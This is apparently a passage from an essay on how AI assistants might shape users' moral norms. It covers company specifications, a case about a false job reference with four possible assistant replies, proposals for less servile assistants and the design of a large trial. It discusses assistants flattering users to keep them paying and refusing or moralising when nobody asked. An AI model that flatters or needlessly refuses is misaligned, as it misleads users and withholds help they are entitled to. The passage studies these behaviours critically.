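One response is for companies to judge as little as possible. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, it says that an assistant asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write the plan without first raising questions about ethics. This approach reduces the number of moral judgments a company makes, but it can't eliminate them, because helping without comment also implies a judgment.

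Another response is to rely on norms that almost everyone shares. Askell and colleagues aim for value judgments that a wide range of people "can feel reasonably comfortable with", and concede that this isn't fully neutral. This approach works for norms such as telling people about mistakes that affect them. It works less well for questions on which decent people differ, such as how far loyalty to a friend excuses a generous reference. Publishing the specification is valuable because it lets outsiders criticise it, but it doesn't give them a vote. The legitimacy objection is therefore strong against detailed moral guidance, but much weaker against a short list of widely shared norms.

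The worry about uniformity is that one assistant's moral leanings reach everyone who uses it. MacAskill and Davidson think the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters. But variety helps only if the characters differ in ways that matter, and models from different companies share some moral biases.

Uniformity can be good. A professional code, for example, exists to make all bookkeepers treat clients' money the same way. The danger is spreading a mistaken norm, because it may outlast the assistant that spread it. Suppose an assistant's influence led all 100 bookkeepers in Granovetter's second crowd to hide their errors. If the developer then fixed the assistant, each bookkeeper would still see 99 colleagues hiding their errors, enough to meet every threshold in the crowd, so all of them would keep hiding their own. This is a reason to leave contested questions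 to users, and to try a new trait on some users before giving it to all of them.

Wiblin objects on grounds of autonomy, telling MacAskill that many people get "the creeps" from an AI that weighs their request against an agenda of making them better people. They might accept nudges from an assistant whose values they share, but not from one built by people with very different commitments. MacAskill replies that AIs should have broad, uncontroversial prosocial drives but not promote a particular moral view. For example, an assistant might nudge someone in a direction she would endorse if she thought about it.

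The problem with this answer is that the assistant has to guess what she would endorse, and she may not notice the nudge, so she may not correct it. The experiment with warning labels suggests that telling users an assistant nudges them would protect them less than one might hope.

It is safer to apply moral standards to the assistant's own conduct than to the user's. An assistant that tells the bookkeeper it made a double payment isn't steering her. She can follow its example, ignore it or find it tiresome. Askell and colleagues suggest treating an influence as suspect if the one exerting it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it. Developers could apply this test for manipulation to themselves. A company could comfortably disclose that it made its assistant candid partly in the hope that candor would spread, but it would find it harder to disclose that it made its assistant praise users so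 that they would keep paying.

### A reference for a friend

Suppose the bookkeeper's friend worked with her for three years. Clients liked him, but he often filed late. He is now applying for a payroll job, and she asks the assistant to write a reference saying he never missed a deadline. The new employer would rely on the letter, and a more punctual applicant could lose the job because of it.

The companies' honesty rules don't settle what the assistant should do. Askell and colleagues apply their rules only to what Claude itself asserts, and in this letter the bookkeeper would be making the assertion. Claude would have to weigh the harm to the employer and others against the benefit to her. Under the Model Spec, an assistant shouldn't mislead third parties by default, but OpenAI allows explicit instructions to override that default, so the assistant would have to decide the case by other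 rules. Four designs are possible.

| Design | Possible reply | What it might teach her | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | A polished letter with the false claim | People do this for their friends | Nothing, unless the employer finds out |
| Refuse flatly | "I can't help with that." | Something is wrong with the request, but not what | The letter, and time spent guessing why |
| Refuse with reasons | "The employer would rely on that claim, and it isn't true." | It is wrong to mislead people who rely on her word | The letter, and perhaps some embarrassment |
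| Help with an honest version | "I left out the claim about deadlines because it isn't true. This letter focuses on his work with clients." | She can be loyal to a friend without lying for him | A weaker letter, and perhaps an awkward talk with him |

She learns the most from the assistant's compliance if she was unsure whether the request was acceptable. She could also find the lie easier to send because she didn't have to type it herself. A flat refusal avoids both problems, but it gives her nothing to apply to the next case, and she can write the false sentence herself in a minute.

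A refusal with reasons gives her a norm she could use elsewhere, but she gets it instead of the letter she asked for. Askell and colleagues count it as a failure if Claude moralises when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, or if it refuses a borderline request without considering alternatives. They also don't require it to explain a refusal. A developer who follows them closely will sometimes give up the most instructive reply to avoid preaching.

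The honest version has the most advantages. Machines seem to have encouraged good conduct mainly where they made it easier, and this reply makes honesty easier by giving her a letter she can sign. But the assistant must tell her what it changed. Otherwise she may miss the change and learn nothing, or notice it later and feel tricked. Askell and colleagues likewise object to giving people a watered-down result without telling them.

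It is harder to say what makes the letter honest. Leaving out the late filings could still mislead a payroll office, where a late filing means late wages. OpenAI says an assistant lies by omission when it deliberately withholds information that would materially change someone's understanding. But employers know that friends write favourable references, so silence about deadlines misleads them less than a false claim would. If the employer's form asks directly about punctuality, leaving out the late filings is no longer an option. The assistant could then suggest a true answer with context, perhaps that he was often late with filings but met the dates that mattered most to clients, if that is what happened.

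The friend has the most to lose from the honest version. If he loses the job, the bookkeeper may decide that honesty is easy for software that has no friends, and the example will have failed. Nobody has compared the four designs, so their effects on users' norms are guesses. The case for the honest version doesn't depend on those guesses, because that version gives her something useful without lying to the employer.

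### Five proposals for a less servile assistant

Gu and colleagues also suggest how developers might prevent norm leakage. Their assistant would:

1. keep a neutral, non-subservient stance even when users issue blunt commands;
2. answer demeaning or exploitative prompts with calm assertiveness, where current assistants might silently comply;
3. state the norm explicitly when a request crosses a line of civility;
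4. stay respectful without flattery, unwarranted agreement or indiscriminate praise;
5. make the boundary between human and machine explicit, especially when a conversation passes from an AI to a person.

The fourth has the strongest support. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattered users were less willing to repair their relationships than users who received disapproving responses. That is a good reason to reduce flattery, whether or not people learn moral norms from how assistants behave. The result isn't evidence that they do, since those users had changed their view of their own quarrels.

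Non-subservience is harder to assess because it is hard to picture. A bookkeeper who types "fix total in B12" is no ruder than when she presses a key. A reply that hinted otherwise would be irritating and would misrepresent the norm, since curt instructions are fine in a spreadsheet. Tey and colleagues also found that merely believing a partner was an AI made people harsher, and changing the assistant's stance might not change that.

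Harrell and Traeger's results give weak support to the second and third proposals. Their tit-for-tat bots seemed to encourage more cooperation than bots that always cooperated. But the tit-for-tat bots made defectors lose points, and an assistant that calmly objects and then does the work imposes no such loss. Users could easily learn that they can ignore its objections without consequence.

An assistant that objects by acting hurt would be claiming feelings that nobody can verify, and would blur the boundary that the fifth proposal is meant to sharpen. It could instead point out how the user's words may affect other people. If the bookkeeper dictates "Tell him his figures are garbage again", the assistant might reply that her colleague is likely to read this as contempt and offer a version that names the two wrong cells. The assistant would then be stating a norm about how to treat people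 just as she is about to break it.

The evidence on the fifth proposal is mixed. In Jiang and colleagues' game, clear labels helped people keep separate expectations of humans and bots, and Kim and McGill's results suggest that machines do less damage when they seem less human. Gu and colleagues suggest that voices and interfaces could be made deliberately unlike human ones. But if believing that a partner is a bot makes people harsher, reminding users all day that they are talking to a machine could make them harsher still. A notice at the handoff, such as "You are now writing to Daniel in accounts", is probably better, because it appears just when users need to change their manners and takes only a second to read.

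Gu and colleagues say that such designs could reduce the problem, make it worse or have unintended effects, and that careful experiments are the only way to find out.

### A trial that could decide

Gu and colleagues suggest that such an experiment compare models tuned for maximum deference with models tuned for humility and non-subservience. These models would differ in several ways at once, so a developer who saw a difference between the two groups of users wouldn't know what to change. Gu and colleagues also cite a four-week study in which people who used AI more reported more emotional dependence and less socialising. The study had no group without AI, and people who were already lonely may have used AI more.

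A decisive trial would randomly assign office workers to use one of two versions of the same assistant for months, with the versions differing in only one trait. When the first version makes a mistake, it tells the user: "I entered that payment twice. I've removed it, and the correct total is £4,310." The second makes the same correction but records it only in a log that the user can open. Because both versions correct the error, the experiment wouldn't harm clients. Announcing mistakes could make the first version seem less accurate, and people who think their assistant is sloppy may become more careful for that reason alone. Researchers would therefore also need to track how reliable users think their assistant is.

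The outcomes should concern people. Before the trial, after six months, and again a month after participants lose access, researchers would measure:

- injunctive norms, with Krupka and Weber's matching game, played against people outside the trial and concerning an employee who corrects an error without telling the client;
- descriptive norms, by paying them for accurate estimates of how many office workers in a hundred told someone about their last mistake;
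- conduct, by hiring them through a separate website to type up receipts for a small business, then showing them an error of theirs that they can report only by giving up part of a bonus.

A further question about what AI assistants usually do would reveal whether participants had learned only about machines.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect, *d*, measured in standard deviations. For two equal groups, the usual formula is

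*n* per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. Earlier experiments give an idea of what effect size to plan for.

| Effect size (*d*) | Where an effect of this size appeared | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
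| 0.24 | Harsher ratings just after a chat with an "AI" | About 270 |
| 0.10 | Slanted discussion of social media, three weeks later | About 1,570 |
| 0.03 | Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income | About 17,400 |

An effect of 0.1 is a sensible target. It is about as large as the most durable influence in Velez and colleagues' study. If half of one group reported their error in the receipts, an effect of this size would mean that about 55 percent of the other group did. The trial needs 3,140 people, with 1,570 in each group.

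If a quarter of participants dropped out, researchers would have to recruit about 2,090 people per group. If four in ten never saw the assistant make a mistake, the average effect would shrink to 0.06 and the trial would need about 4,360 per group, so it should recruit people who use an assistant every day. Measuring everyone beforehand and adjusting for those scores would cut the original requirement by 36 percent, to about 1,000 per group, if first and last scores had a correlation of 0.6. A third group of 1,570 who kept their usual assistant would show whether announced errors had made people more candid or silent corrections had made them less so.

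A trial of this size would be informative even if it found no effect. With 1,570 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.07 standard deviations, so an estimate of zero would rule out an average effect as large as 0.1. Developers would still have good reason to make assistants admit their mistakes, because users need to know which figures have changed, but they would have much less reason to expect the bookkeeper to do the same on the next call to a client.
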